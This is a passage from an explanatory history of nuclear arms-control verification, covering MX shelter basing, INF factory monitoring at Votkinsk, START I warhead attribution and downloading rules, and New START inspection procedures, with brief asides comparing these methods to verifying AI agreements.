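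To make the missiles countable, the Air Force planned to bring each one into its cluster of 23 shelters by a special road and then close the cluster, so that a second missile could not easily arrive unnoticed. The shelters would also have roof ports that crews could open, so that satellite photographs could confirm that only one shelter contained a missile. The photographs would also show which shelter it was in, so the crews would then have to close the ports and shuffle the contents again.

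Moscow objected that the shelters were themselves fixed launchers, which SALT II did not allow either side to add. Counting all 4,600 would also have put the United States at more than twice the overall ceiling of 2,250. Washington answered that a shelter could not fire anything by itself. The power supplies, communications and other launch equipment would travel with the missile, so there would be 200 launchers.

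This reading of the treaty seems right. But the United States had insisted on counting every silo at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk because it could not tell which ones held MIRVed missiles. The main difference was that the Americans were offering to open the roofs, while the Soviets had made no such offer for their silos.

The precedent was a more serious problem. If the Soviets copied the system, they would have thousands of empty shelters, with roads, crews and command posts already in place. They could then quickly fill the shelters with stored missiles, openly or in secret. Filling all 4,600 shelters with ten-warhead missiles would raise the total from 2,000 warheads to 46,000. *Arms Control Considerations and MX Basing Options* concluded that future agreements would need unprecedented cooperation in counting, and that American negotiators would have to design each procedure with a hypothetical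 Soviet system in mind.

The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that the whole system would cost about $43 billion up to 2000, in 1980 dollars. It is hard to say how much of this was due to arms control. Vertical shelters would have withstood a nuclear attack better than the horizontal ones the Air Force chose, but officials were unsure how anyone could count the missiles in them. GAO's *The MX Weapon System* found in 1981 that the main verification method should be enough to prevent secret additions, and that the "view ports" appeared unnecessary. The Heritage Foundation's *MX Deployment* (1981) reported complaints from the right that SALT had dictated the basing plan.

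Nobody ever tried the ports. The U.S. Army Center of Military History's *Department of the Army Historical Summary, FY 1982* (1988) reports that the Reagan administration announced on 2 October 1981 that it would abandon the shelters and put 100 MX missiles in Minuteman silos.

### The factory gate at Votkinsk

The INF Treaty of 1987 eliminated the SS-20 along with all other American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union declared 405 deployed SS-20s and another 245 in storage. A count of deployed launchers would have missed more than a third of the missiles.

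But the treaty allowed the SS-25, the mobile ICBM that the Reagan administration had called a violation of SALT II. The Soviets had assembled SS-20s at a plant in Votkinsk and went on to assemble SS-25s there. The two missiles' first stages looked alike from the outside, and the SS-25 was bigger, so its canister could have concealed an SS-20.

The treaty dealt with this by letting up to 30 American inspectors live at Votkinsk and watch the plant's gate around the clock for up to 13 years. They could check any departing vehicle large enough to carry an SS-20, and could have a few missile canisters opened each year. They also X-rayed part of each missile to distinguish an SS-25's second stage from an SS-20's.

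The Soviets worried that the images would reveal too much about a missile they were still deploying. In March 1990, while the two sides argued about how to operate the machine, the Soviets shipped out several missiles that had not been X-rayed. Soviet inspectors, in turn, lived in Magna, Utah, and monitored a plant that had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II.

START I used factory monitoring to count missiles as well as to enforce a ban. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*, an online copy of the American government's commentary, an ICBM became subject to the treaty as soon as it left the factory. The other side could monitor the plants that assembled missiles for mobile launchers. With *N*₀ for the missiles a country declared at the start, *P* for those that had since left the plant, *F* for those it had fired and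 *E* for those it had eliminated, the number remaining should be

$$N = N_0 + P - F - E$$

If a country declared 300 missiles, built 40, fired 10 in tests and eliminated 25, it should have 305. Inspectors could observe production, *P*, directly, and firings and eliminations were fairly easy to observe. The starting count, *N*₀, was the weak point, because inspectors watching the gate could not detect missiles that the owner had hidden before they arrived. If the owner had a secret second plant, *P* would be wrong too.

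START I made it riskier to assemble mobile ICBMs in secret by limiting where each side could keep the large solid-fuel motors for the missiles' first stages. A single motor in the wrong place was a violation, so inspectors didn't have to find a complete missile.

Serial numbers helped inspectors account for missiles outside the factory. Each missile for a mobile launcher had its own production number, which its owner had to report to the other side. Without these numbers, a government could have claimed that it had already declared any extra missile that inspectors found. Numbering the missiles was cheap and revealed almost nothing about them, but the owner applied the numbers itself, so it could have put the same number on two missiles and hoped that inspectors never saw both.

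Mayhew and colleagues describe the general approach as following each weapon from when it enters the accounts until it is eliminated or converted. They caution that none of the methods is reliable by itself.

The United States also had to accept monitoring of one of its own missiles. START I classified the MX, or Peacekeeper, as a mobile ICBM, although the Air Force had never tested or deployed it on a mobile launcher. Soviet and later Russian monitors could therefore watch the plant in Promontory, Utah, that made its first stage.

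### Three warheads or one

The monitors at Votkinsk could not check missiles that were already in the field. The Soviets were moving SS-25s into some former SS-20 bases. American inspectors there needed to know that a canister did not contain an SS-20, but opening it would have exposed the missile.

The two sides agreed to measure radiation instead. The plutonium in a warhead gives off neutrons, some of which pass through the missile's nose and the canister. An SS-20 carried three warheads and an SS-25 carried one, so the strength and pattern of the neutrons outside the canister differed. In 1989 American specialists took reference readings from both missiles in the Soviet Union. Inspectors could then hold a detector at set positions beside a canister and compare the results with those readings.

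This was the close-range detector that Potter had described, but it worked only for two known missiles and could not count warheads in general. It would not have identified an SS-20 without its warheads, and it depended on the Soviets having presented genuine missiles for the reference readings. An advantage of its simple neutron count was that it revealed very little about how a warhead works, whereas a detailed gamma-ray measurement might have revealed more.

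### START's spare missiles and sliding roofs

For counting purposes, START I still assumed that each deployed launcher contained one missile, even if inspectors found it empty. A missile removed for maintenance was not counted again if it stayed at the base. The treaty also added limits that made the assumption safer.

| Item | Limit for each side |
|---|---:|
| Spare missiles for mobile launchers | 250 |
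| Spare mobile launchers, including those for tests and training | 110 |
| Spare missiles at a base for mobile launchers | 2 of each type deployed there |
| Spare missiles at a silo base | 2 with six sets of loading equipment, or 4 with two sets |
| Storage and repair sites for ICBMs and SLBMs | 50 |

The choice for silo bases accommodated existing Soviet practice. Either option slowed reloading, because a crew needs both a missile and the equipment to lower it into the silo. The limit on storage sites protected the inspections. Each side could make only a certain number of visits, so the other could have weakened the inspections by adding sites. In 1990 neither side had more than ten, so neither had to change anything to meet the limit.

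The treaty finally defined rapid reload as reloading a silo in less than 12 hours or a mobile launcher in less than four. It banned both carrying out a rapid reload and building systems for it, so it would have covered an exercise like the one Beard described if the crews had worked fast enough. A 13-hour reload was legal, though it would have failed the informal American standard of 1980.

START required most sites that stored missiles to be at least 100 kilometres from launchers for the same type, with exceptions for two existing Soviet depots. A truck averaging 25 kilometres an hour would take four hours to cover that distance, and reloading a mobile launcher counted as rapid only within four hours. START still didn't limit the total number of spare missiles for silos. It was stricter about mobile missiles, presumably because a launcher on a truck is much easier to hide than a silo.

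To count the launchers themselves, the negotiators required crews to keep them in known places most of the time. Road-mobile launchers had to be based in a "restricted area" of no more than five square kilometres, with at most ten launchers, all for the same type of missile. The garages there could not be big enough to hold more launchers than the owner had declared. Crews could train and disperse in a "deployment area" around the restricted areas, which could cover up to 125,000 square kilometres, almost the size of England.

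At the other side's request, the owner also had to open the garage roofs and show the launchers to satellites. This was very similar to what the Air Force had planned for the MX, except that the Soviets didn't have to hide which garage held a missile, because they could drive the missiles away in a crisis.

A launcher could leave the deployment area only to move to another site or to disperse in an emergency. Moves between sites had to finish within 25 days, and at any one time no more than 15 per cent of the road-mobile force, or five launchers if that was greater, could be outside the restricted areas for such moves. The owner had to report these moves, but not routine trips within a deployment area.

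The rules made mobile missiles countable but also more vulnerable to a surprise attack. A circle of five square kilometres is only about 2.5 kilometres across, and a launcher in a garage has much less protection than a missile in a silo. One large warhead could have destroyed all ten launchers before they dispersed, whereas the MX plan would have forced an attacker to use 23 warheads for each missile.

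## START I, 1991: an agreed number of warheads for each missile and bomber

The rules on garages, spare missiles and factory gates helped each side count the other's missiles. START I, which President George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in Moscow on 31 July 1991, also converted that count into warheads and limited the total to 6,000 for each side. In the American government's commentary on the treaty, available from the Federation of American Scientists, a warhead in this sense is "a unit of account" rather than a physical object. The treaty text calls the object on top of the missile a "reentry vehicle" and uses "warhead" for the number that the two governments agreed to assign to each missile or bomber, whatever it actually carried.

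### The limits

Each side had seven years from the treaty's entry into force to reach the final limits, with interim limits of 9,150 warheads after three years and 7,950 after five. The Soviet Union broke up five months after the signing, and the treaty entered into force only in December 1994, after Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had taken over the Soviet obligations. The final limits therefore applied from December 2001.

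| | Limit | United States, September 1990 | Soviet Union, September 1990 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Deployed missiles with their launchers, plus heavy bombers | 1,600 | 2,246 | 2,500 |
| Heavy ICBMs | 154 | 0 | 308 |
| All warheads | 6,000 | 10,563 | 10,271 |
| Warheads on ICBMs and SLBMs | 4,900 | 8,210 | 9,416 |
| Warheads on heavy ICBMs | 1,540 | 0 | 3,080 |
| Warheads on mobile ICBMs | 1,100 | 0 | 618 |
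| Throw-weight of ICBMs and SLBMs, in tonnes | 3,600 | 2,361 | 6,626 |

The treaty halved the SS-18 force, which critics of SALT II had most wanted to see cut. In a separate exchange of letters, the Soviets promised to eliminate at least 22 SS-18 launchers a year, or 154 over seven years. The throw-weight limit also required cuts only from the Soviet Union, which had to reduce its total by 46 per cent, while the United States could have increased its own by half.

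Under the treaty's counting rules, the cuts in total warheads were almost equal, at 43 per cent for the United States and 42 per cent for the Soviet Union. The real cuts depended on how closely the agreed number of warheads for each missile and bomber matched the number it carried.

### A number for every type of missile

Article III gives each existing type of missile an attribution number, listed in a memorandum attached to the treaty. The September 1990 data, tabulated by the Federation of American Scientists (1991), show how these numbers applied to each side's forces.

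| Missile | Launchers | Warheads attributed to each | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **United States** | | | |
| Minuteman II | 450 | 1 | 450 |
| Minuteman III | 500 | 3 | 1,500 |
| Peacekeeper (MX) | 50 | 10 | 500 |
| Poseidon | 192 | 10 | 1,920 |
| Trident I | 384 | 8 | 3,072 |
| Trident II | 96 | 8 | 768 |
| **Soviet Union** | | | |
| SS-11 | 326 | 1 | 326 |
| SS-13 | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| SS-17 | 47 | 4 | 188 |
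| SS-18 | 308 | 10 | 3,080 |
| SS-19 | 300 | 6 | 1,800 |
| SS-24 | 89 | 10 | 890 |
| SS-25 | 288 | 1 | 288 |
| SS-N-6 | 192 | 1 | 192 |
| SS-N-8 | 280 | 1 | 280 |
| SS-N-17 | 12 | 1 | 12 |
| SS-N-18 | 224 | 3 | 672 |
| SS-N-20 | 120 | 10 | 1,200 |
| SS-N-23 | 112 | 4 | 448 |

Reagan and Gorbachev had settled all but one of these numbers at their Washington summit in December 1987. The numbers for the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19 equal the tested maximums in SALT II. The Minuteman III had flown with seven reentry vehicles, but START counted only the three it carried. 500 missiles therefore counted as 1,500 warheads instead of 3,500.

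The Soviets had good reason to accept the lower figure. START banned both sides from testing or deploying a missile with more reentry vehicles than its attribution number and, unlike SALT II, gave inspectors the right to check.

The number of warheads attributed to a missile was therefore also the most reentry vehicles it was allowed to carry. It could carry fewer, so the treaty count could be higher than the actual number of warheads on missiles, but not lower. The only exception was the SS-11. Some SS-11s carried three reentry vehicles that could not be aimed separately, but *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Agreed Statements* confirms that each missile still counted as one warhead. A new missile with the same arrangement would have counted as three.

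Neither side could reopen the attribution numbers by questioning the data. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Memorandum of Understanding* explains that most figures in the memorandum were only declarations, which the other side could challenge later without being told it had already agreed to them. But both governments had agreed to the warhead numbers and throw-weights listed for existing missiles. An agreed throw-weight for the SS-13 would have prevented much of the argument over the SS-25 a few years earlier.

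The sale of Trident II missiles to Britain left a small gap in the counting rules. American negotiators insisted that Britain could test and deploy the missile with any number of warheads without changing the American attribution number of eight. American stations could help track the British tests, and only missiles launched from American soil counted as American. A British submarine could therefore have shown that a Trident II worked with more than eight reentry vehicles, but the Soviets said they were satisfied with the American assurances.

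### Empty tubes that counted as full

To get the number of missiles to multiply by the attribution number, START went back to counting launchers. According to the text in the U.S. State Department's *START Treaty*, each deployed launcher "shall be considered to contain" one deployed missile. Silos and submarine tubes counted whether or not a missile had arrived. A silo began to count once builders had finished digging and pouring the concrete, or 12 months after they broke ground if that came first. A submarine's tubes began to count when the shipyard launched the vessel.

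A launcher had to count as full even if it was built for a missile that had never flown, but nobody could attribute warheads to an untested missile. According to the American commentary, the owner would have to declare that the launcher held an existing type of missile, and later notify the other side of a conversion.

The parties applied the rule literally, even to two old American missile submarines that no longer carried missiles. The Navy wanted to use them to carry combat swimmers without paying to destroy the 16 launch tubes on each. The Soviets could ask to see the tubes opened twice a year to confirm that they were empty of missiles. But each tube still counted as a Poseidon with ten warheads, so each submarine used up 160 warheads of the American allowance. The American total for July 1997, published by the Arms Control Association, still includes 320 Poseidon warheads.

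The Arms Control Association's *U.S. and Russian/Soviet Strategic Nuclear Forces* notes that Ukraine had sent all of its nuclear warheads to Russia but was still dismantling the missiles and bombers that had carried them. Ukraine therefore still had accountable nuclear weapons under START's rules.

The parties accepted these absurdities because the alternative was to argue about each empty launcher. An inspector who looks into an empty tube learns only that it is empty that day. Destroying a launcher is much harder to reverse than emptying it, and the other side could verify the destruction.

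The rule also counted warheads added in existing silos. Between 1990 and 1997 the number of warheads attributed to Minuteman IIIs rose from 1,500 to 1,845, as the Air Force put these missiles in silos that had held single-warhead Minuteman IIs. Each swap added two warheads to the count but no launchers, so it would not have affected the total under the 1972 freeze.

### The 40 per cent rule

A list could not cover missiles that did not exist yet, so the attribution number for a new type was the largest number of reentry vehicles in any test flight. As in SALT II, rehearsed releases counted too. If a test released six reentry vehicles and rehearsed two more releases, the missile would be counted as carrying eight warheads.

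But the owner decides what to test, so a government could build a missile big enough for several warheads, test it with only one, and claim an attribution number of one. A developer could similarly understate an AI model's abilities by testing it only on easy tasks.

START dealt with this by setting a minimum based on weight. With *T* for the missile's throw-weight and *w* for the weight of the lightest reentry vehicle it had carried in a test, the attribution number *A* had to satisfy

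$$A \geq \left\lceil \frac{0.4\,T}{w} \right\rceil - 1$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose a new missile has a throw-weight of 1,000 kilograms and has flown only with a single reentry vehicle of 150 kilograms. Forty per cent of the throw-weight is 400 kilograms, and 400 divided by 150 is 2.67, which rounds up to 3. Subtracting one leaves 2, so the missile counts as at least two warheads, even though nobody has ever seen it carry more than one.

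To keep the count at one, the owner would need a heavier reentry vehicle. The treaty uses the nearest integer smaller than the result, so a result of exactly 2 gives one warhead. A single reentry vehicle therefore had to weigh at least a fifth of the throw-weight, or 200 kilograms in this example. SALT II had banned single reentry vehicles lighter than half the throw-weight. START allowed lighter ones but counted the missile's spare capacity as additional warheads.

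The 40 per cent figure was a compromise. According to the American commentary, modern missiles use roughly half of their throw-weight for reentry vehicles and the rest for fuel, guidance and the dispensing mechanism. Some Soviet designs were less efficient, and the Soviet Union insisted on 40 per cent so that the rule would never attribute more warheads to a missile than it could carry. At 50 per cent, the missile in the example would have counted as carrying three warheads.

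Once a new type had a number, the owner could not test it with lighter reentry vehicles or a higher throw-weight if the formula would then give a larger number. This kept the owner from getting around the minimum by delaying such tests. Existing types were exempt from the formula. The SS-25 had the same 1,000-kilogram throw-weight as the missile in the example, but it counted as one warhead because that was its listed number.

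The parties also made an exception for missiles that carried several reentry vehicles in a "fundamentally new" way. They had to agree whether the 40 per cent rule applied to such a missile, and until they did, the tested maximum would stand. They defined a fundamentally new design only by listing what it was not. For instance, it could not have a bus that sent reentry vehicles to different targets one after another. To limit the harm from this loose definition, they allowed each side only two such types and required that satellites and other national technical means be able to confirm the difference.

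### Taking warheads off

START also let each side reduce the attribution numbers of some existing missiles by removing warheads, which negotiators called downloading. This was much cheaper than destroying silos or submarines, but easier to undo. START did not require either side to destroy any warheads, and the only missiles it could require them to destroy were mobile ICBMs above the limit on spares. A government could therefore keep the warheads it had removed and later put them back on the missiles, which is called uploading.

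The treaty therefore capped each side's total reduction from downloading at 1,250 warheads at any one time. If a side had used the whole allowance, stored the warheads and then uploaded them all, it would have been about a fifth over the limit of 6,000. The United States could download the Minuteman III and two other missile types. Taking all 500 Minuteman IIIs from three warheads to one would have used 1,000 of its allowance and left 250 for the other two types.

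How hard it was to upload a missile depended partly on the reentry-vehicle platform, the part that holds the reentry vehicles in place. A platform with three mountings and one reentry vehicle has two places ready for more. The rules were stricter for the Minuteman III than for other missiles:

| | Minuteman III | Other existing types (except the SS-N-18) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest total reduction | 1,250, shared with the other types | 500 |
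| Largest reduction on one missile | 2, since it started at 3 | 4 |
| When the owner had to destroy and replace the platform | After any reduction | After a reduction of more than 2 |

The United States could thus have cut a Trident II from eight warheads to six and kept the old platform with two empty places. Cutting it to five would have required a new platform. But the treaty did not define "reentry vehicle platform", so each side decided for itself what to destroy, and neither had a right to verify that the other had destroyed it.

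Other restrictions made downloading easier to check. All missiles of the same type at an ICBM base had to have the same attribution number, as did all missiles of the same type at submarine bases on the same ocean. An inspector therefore only needed to know where a missile was based to know the most reentry vehicles it could carry. If a side downloaded a type other than the Minuteman III or SS-N-18, it also could not give any new missile of the same class more warheads than the downloaded one. For example, if it reduced an ICBM to six warheads, none of its new ICBMs could count as more than six.

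The SS-18 could not be downloaded, so its agreed number of warheads had to stay at ten. This was probably because the United States wanted the Soviets to destroy SS-18 silos, and a lower number would have made the remaining missiles look less dangerous than they were.

The SS-N-18, a Soviet submarine missile, received the most generous treatment. At the 1987 summit the two sides had counted it as carrying seven warheads. In late 1990 the Soviets said they had already reduced every SS-N-18 to three warheads and destroyed the old platforms. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze confirmed this in a letter to US Secretary of State James Baker and added that the new front ends could not hold more than three.

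The Americans agreed to list the missile at three warheads, but the four removed from each one counted against the Soviet downloading allowance. With 224 missiles deployed, this used 896 of the allowance and left the Soviets 354 for everything else. The compromise was sensible because the Soviets got credit for a real reduction, and if Shevardnadze's assurances were wrong, any warheads they could put back were at least within the allowance.

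The United States later used downloading too. Treaty data reproduced by the Acronym Institute attribute 1,200 warheads to 500 Minuteman IIIs, 300 fewer than at the original three per missile. This is consistent with the Air Force having reduced 150 of the missiles from three warheads to one.

### The bomber discount

The treaty deliberately undercounted the warheads on bombers. Each of the first 150 American bombers equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads but could carry up to 20 missiles. Together, the 150 bombers counted as 1,500 warheads and could carry 3,000. Each of the first 180 such Soviet bombers counted as eight warheads and could carry up to 16 missiles. Each additional bomber counted as the maximum number of missiles for which any bomber of its type and variant was equipped.

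Each of the other nuclear bombers counted as one warhead, regardless of how many bombs or short-range missiles it carried. If each of the 95 American B-1s had carried 16 bombs, the force would have had 1,520 weapons but counted as 95.

The strategic reason for the discount was that bombers are poor weapons for a surprise attack. They take hours to reach their targets, which gives the other side warning, and their crews can turn back. They also have to get past air defences, which START did not limit. The negotiators, particularly the Americans, wanted each side to rely less on fast missiles that could destroy silos and more on weapons better suited to retaliation. The discount was larger for bombers without cruise missiles because they had to fly close to defended targets, whereas bombers with cruise missiles could fire from far away.

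Using an agreed number was also practical, because a count of the weapons actually on bombers would have quickly gone out of date. START limited the bombers equipped to carry cruise missiles, but not the missiles themselves.

The Soviets objected that the rule undercounted American cruise missiles. The two sides compromised by ending the discount above 150 bombers and allowing each bomber at most 20 missiles. The American commentary describes the result as roughly balanced, because the discount could leave up to 1,500 American warheads and 1,440 Soviet ones uncounted.

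That comparison reflects the rules but not the forces each side had. In September 1990 the United States had 189 cruise-missile bombers, enough to use the whole discount. The Soviet Union had 99, which used little more than half of its allowance. The United States also had 385 other nuclear bombers, against 63 on the Soviet side. Nitze had warned about this kind of counting rule in 1987, but here the undercount mostly favoured his own country.

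The Americans could also choose which bombers fell outside the discount. Their 39 extra cruise-missile bombers counted as 12 warheads each, the number for the B-52G. If they had put B-52Hs in this group instead, at 20 each, their total would have been 312 higher.

A larger problem is that the limit of 6,000 did not say how many weapons a side could have. Imagine an American force with 4,900 warheads on missiles, 100 cruise-missile bombers and 100 other bombers. It would count as exactly 6,000 warheads:

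$$4{,}900 + (100 \times 10) + (100 \times 1) = 6{,}000$$

With 20 cruise missiles on each of the first 100 bombers and 16 bombs on each of the others, it would have 8,500 weapons:

$$4{,}900 + (100 \times 20) + (100 \times 16) = 8{,}500$$

Counting a bomb on a slow airplane for less than a warhead on an SS-18 was reasonable if the limit was meant to make a first strike less attractive, but it was a serious weakness if the aim was to reduce the damage a nuclear war could do. The treaty's supporters claimed both benefits, although the same number could not really measure both.

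### Ten nose cones a year

The attribution numbers were credible because inspectors could now look at reentry vehicles. Each side could make ten reentry-vehicle inspections a year to confirm that a missile carried no more warheads than the number attributed to it. The owner opened the front of the missile and could cover the reentry vehicles so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design. This was close to the visit that Perry had thought the United States would be unlikely to accept in the 1970s.

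Ten inspections a year may have been enough to deter large-scale cheating, though ten is not many for a force of several hundred missiles. Suppose a side secretly overloaded one missile in ten, and each inspection covered one missile chosen at random. The chance of missing every overloaded missile would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, after one year and 12 per cent after two. Inspectors would be much less likely to find cheating limited to a handful of missiles, but cheating on that scale would not have mattered much.

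Choosing missiles at random for inspection only helps if the owner cannot keep those with too many warheads out of the inspectors' reach. Submarines in dry dock were exempt from these inspections, so the treaty allowed no more than two submarines in dry dock near each submarine base. It also banned underground shelters that missile submarines could enter. The Soviets had begun building three such shelters, which they said were unrelated to the treaty's subject, but they agreed never to let any vessel enter them.

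Fifteen other inspections a year checked the declared numbers of missiles, launchers and bombers. The two governments had exchanged these numbers before they signed the treaty and agreed to update them every six months, and within five days of any change. The first exchange showed that the Soviet Union had 37 fixed launchers for test flights when the treaty allowed 25, so it would have to destroy 12 before the treaty took effect. Most of the data were public, but the two sides kept the sites' coordinates and diagrams secret at Soviet insistence.

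Many disputes were about small details. The treaty counted the first stage of a missile stored in pieces as a missile, and inspectors had to know whether each stage belonged to a Minuteman II or a Minuteman III. In the U.S. State Department's *START Treaty Supplemental Documents*, the Americans stated that inspectors could go by the decals on the stages, which required some trust because the Americans had applied the decals themselves.

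In a more important dispute, the United States complained in 2005 that Russian covers, and the way Russian crews fitted them, had sometimes prevented inspectors from confirming that a missile carried no more reentry vehicles than its agreed number. A cover has to hide the shape of the reentry vehicles while still letting inspectors count them, which is difficult when several are packed close together.

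### Telemetry without a list

SALT II had banned encryption only when it impeded verification, so the two sides argued about which measurements the Americans needed. START avoided that argument by requiring each side to make nearly all measurements available. During each test flight of an ICBM or SLBM, the owner had to broadcast all the measurements taken on board. It could not encrypt or jam the signal, aim it in a narrow beam that only its own receivers could pick up, or record the data on board and recover the tape instead of broadcasting.

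After the flight, the owner had to hand over tapes of the broadcast, a profile of the missile's acceleration and the information needed to interpret the recordings. These data let analysts estimate throw-weight, which the 40 per cent rule depended on, and count the releases of reentry vehicles. The side that flew more tests could claim back the extra cost of its tapes.

The owner could still protect some data about the front section, including the reentry vehicles, in up to 11 tests a year. One reason was that hot gas surrounds a reentry vehicle as it falls through the atmosphere and can block its radio, so engineers may have to record the data on board. To prevent abuse, the treaty prohibited sending data about the rocket or the bus over the reentry vehicle's channel.

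By the 2000s Russia was developing new missiles while the United States was mostly test-flying old ones. The United States had less to learn from its own tests, so open telemetry helped it more, and Russian officials came to see the exchange as one-sided.

### Almost three times too many

Inspectors checked that a missile carried no more warheads than its attribution number, so a missile carrying fewer always passed. At first this made little difference, because most missiles carried about as many warheads as the treaty counted for them. After the Cold War the United States removed thousands of warheads from its deployed forces, but the treaty count did not fall accordingly.

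In July 2009, five months before START I expired, the United States had about 5,900 warheads under the treaty's counting rules, but the US government's own count of deployed warheads was about 2,100. Russia had about 3,900 under the same rules. Outside estimates put its deployed warheads well below that, but the Russian government did not publish a figure.

Part of the American gap came from launchers that no longer held nuclear missiles. The Air Force had retired its last Peacekeeper in 2005, but the 50 silos still counted as 400 warheads, because the attribution number had by then dropped from ten to eight. The Navy had converted four missile submarines to carry conventional cruise missiles, but their old tubes still counted. The rest of the gap came mainly from missiles that carried fewer warheads than the treaty attributed to them. Each Trident II counted as eight warheads, for instance,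 while outside analysts thought the average missile carried about four.

Lowenthal pointed out in 1982 that a country may as well load a missile with as many warheads as the rules count it as carrying. This incentive can be weak, since the U.S. Navy left about half of the warhead places on its Trident missiles empty. The United States had other reasons to deploy fewer warheads, including the 2002 Moscow Treaty, which limited deployed warheads but had no counting rules of its own.

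The overcount was of some use because the attributed total, excluding empty silos and converted submarines, roughly indicated how many warheads the United States could put back on its missiles. Russian planners worried about that number at least as much as the number already there. The total was still a poor measure of what either side had deployed.

This became a problem when the two governments discussed a successor treaty. In July 2009 Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev agreed on a future limit of between 1,500 and 1,675 warheads, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2017). That limit would have required an American cut of more than 70 per cent under START I's counting rules, but 20 to 30 per cent if it applied to the warheads actually on missiles.

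## New START: counting what each missile carries, and the return to satellites alone

New START's negotiators chose to count the warheads actually on missiles. Obama and Medvedev signed the treaty in Prague on 8 April 2010, and it entered into force on 5 February 2011. Each side had seven years to get down to 1,550 warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, including empty launchers. The treaty had no separate ceilings for heavy missiles, mobile missiles or throw-weight, so each side could choose its own mix of forces.

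### Why the attribution numbers had to go

In *New START* (2010), the retired American diplomat Steven Pifer explains that START I's attribution numbers no longer suited the US Navy, which put different numbers of warheads on different Trident II missiles and planned to continue. He expected the Navy to keep up to 336 Tridents. If each had counted as eight warheads, as under START I, the total would have been 2,688, well over the new limit for the whole American force.

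New START counted the reentry vehicles on each deployed missile. A Minuteman III that could carry three warheads but had only one on board counted as one warhead. According to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, written for the Senate, reentry vehicles with conventional warheads counted too. Pifer notes that excluding them would have required far more intrusive inspections to tell them from nuclear ones.

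The new rule made flight tests less important. START I had relied on telemetry to establish how many warheads a new missile could carry, but New START's limits did not depend on that number. The two sides therefore exchanged telemetry on no more than five launches a year. Pifer reports that American officials said they did not need even that much, and had negotiated for it because some senators cared about telemetry.

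Counting actual loads required much better records, because two missiles of the same type could now count as different numbers of warheads. Every missile and heavy bomber had its own identifying code. When a crew took a missile out of its silo, even for maintenance, its country had five days to report it, and both sides then listed the missile and the silo as non-deployed. The two sides also exchanged full sets of data twice a year.

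Under New START, unlike START I, a missile could fail an inspection by carrying too few warheads. If an inspector found three reentry vehicles on a missile declared to have four, the declaration was false, even though it overstated the size of the force. An AI agreement that counted what each data centre was actually computing, rather than its capacity, would need similarly detailed records and access.

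### One inspection, step by step

Each year, each side could make up to ten "Type One" inspections at bases for missiles, submarines and bombers, and up to eight "Type Two" inspections at places such as storage depots, test ranges and closed bases. The procedure below is for a Type One inspection of a missile in a silo.

The inspectors flew to an agreed point of entry and, usually within four hours, named the base they wanted to visit. The host then had one hour to freeze activity there. After that it could not take missiles or mobile launchers away, open silo doors, or start work on adding or removing reentry vehicles. Morić and Korda (2025) report in *Inspections without Inspectors* that the hour was often long enough for the Russians to drive mobile launchers off the base.

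At the base, the escorts told the inspectors how many reentry vehicles each deployed missile carried, and the inspectors then chose one missile to check. The host so had to commit to a number for every missile before it knew which one the inspectors would pick.

At the silo, the inspectors could confirm they were in the right place with a satellite navigation receiver. They watched from within 50 metres as the crew opened the door. From then on they could keep the rim of the silo in view and check that no vehicle or container approaching it held reentry vehicles. The crew could not remove any reentry vehicles from the missile's front section until the inspectors had finished, except under special procedures for testing whether an object was nuclear.

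The host could show the front section in the silo or take it to a special building. If the host moved it, a few inspectors could each look into the silo for up to three minutes to confirm that the whole section had come off. Inspectors kept the transport vehicle in sight on the way, searched the viewing room beforehand, and could watch or seal the room's exits.

The crew then removed the nose cone and covered the reentry vehicles, out of the inspectors' sight. The covers could be hard or soft, but they had to let inspectors see how many objects were underneath. Each inspector had up to 15 minutes to count the covered objects, from no more than five metres away, and compare the result with the declared number. Afterwards the inspectors could search the room and the nose cone for anything the crew had taken off.

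If the host said that an object on the missile was a decoy or a balancing weight, it had to show that the object was not nuclear, and could use a neutron detector to do so. The detector's operators measured the background radiation at least 50 metres from the missile and used it to calculate a threshold. They then took two readings within two metres of the object. If the average of the two was no higher than the threshold, the object did not count as a warhead.

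This test could only remove an object from the count. Inspectors had no right to confirm that the remaining objects were real warheads, so a dummy would have counted as one. This was sensible because a side had little reason to use up its allowance on dummies, and a test to prove a warhead was real might have revealed something about its design.

The covers caused friction, as they had under START I. This time the Russians complained that the hard covers on Trident II missiles could hide more than eight reentry vehicles.

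### Why a bomber counted as one warhead

Neither country keeps nuclear weapons on its bombers from day to day, so counting actual loads would have put every bomber at zero. The negotiators therefore kept an attribution rule for bombers and counted each one as one warhead, a number Pifer calls "somewhat arbitrary". The American government's analysis describes the rule as a balance between the empty bombers and the weapons stored nearby, and adds that bombers are too slow for a first strike.

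The rule left many weapons uncounted. Sixty B-52Hs with 20 cruise missiles each could deliver 1,200 warheads but would count as 60, compared with 600 under START I. It also rewarded a side for moving warheads from missiles to bombers.

However, a higher count per bomber would have been no closer to what the bombers carried on an ordinary day. Counting the weapons in storage would have required inspecting the bunkers, which New START did not allow. The limit of 700 also discouraged any large shift to bombers, because each bomber took a place under the limit that a missile could have had. The undercount was probably acceptable if the main concern was a surprise attack, since crews would need time to load the bombers and satellites might see them doing it. In a longer war, the limit of 1,550 would have been a poor guide to how many weapons either side could use.

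### What the first figures showed

The first data exchange gave the position in February 2011, and the last full one gave the position in September 2022.

| | Limit | United States, 2011 | Russia, 2011 | United States, 2022 | Russia, 2022 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Warheads | 1,550 | 1,800 | 1,537 | 1,420 | 1,549 |
| Deployed missiles and bombers | 700 | 882 | 521 | 659 | 540 |
| All launchers and bombers | 800 | 1,124 | 865 | 800 | 759 |

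In 2011 the United States had 69 per cent more deployed missiles and bombers than Russia, but only 17 per cent more warheads. Counting launchers alone would have greatly exaggerated the American lead in warheads. Russia was already below two of the three limits, so the United States had to make most of the cuts.

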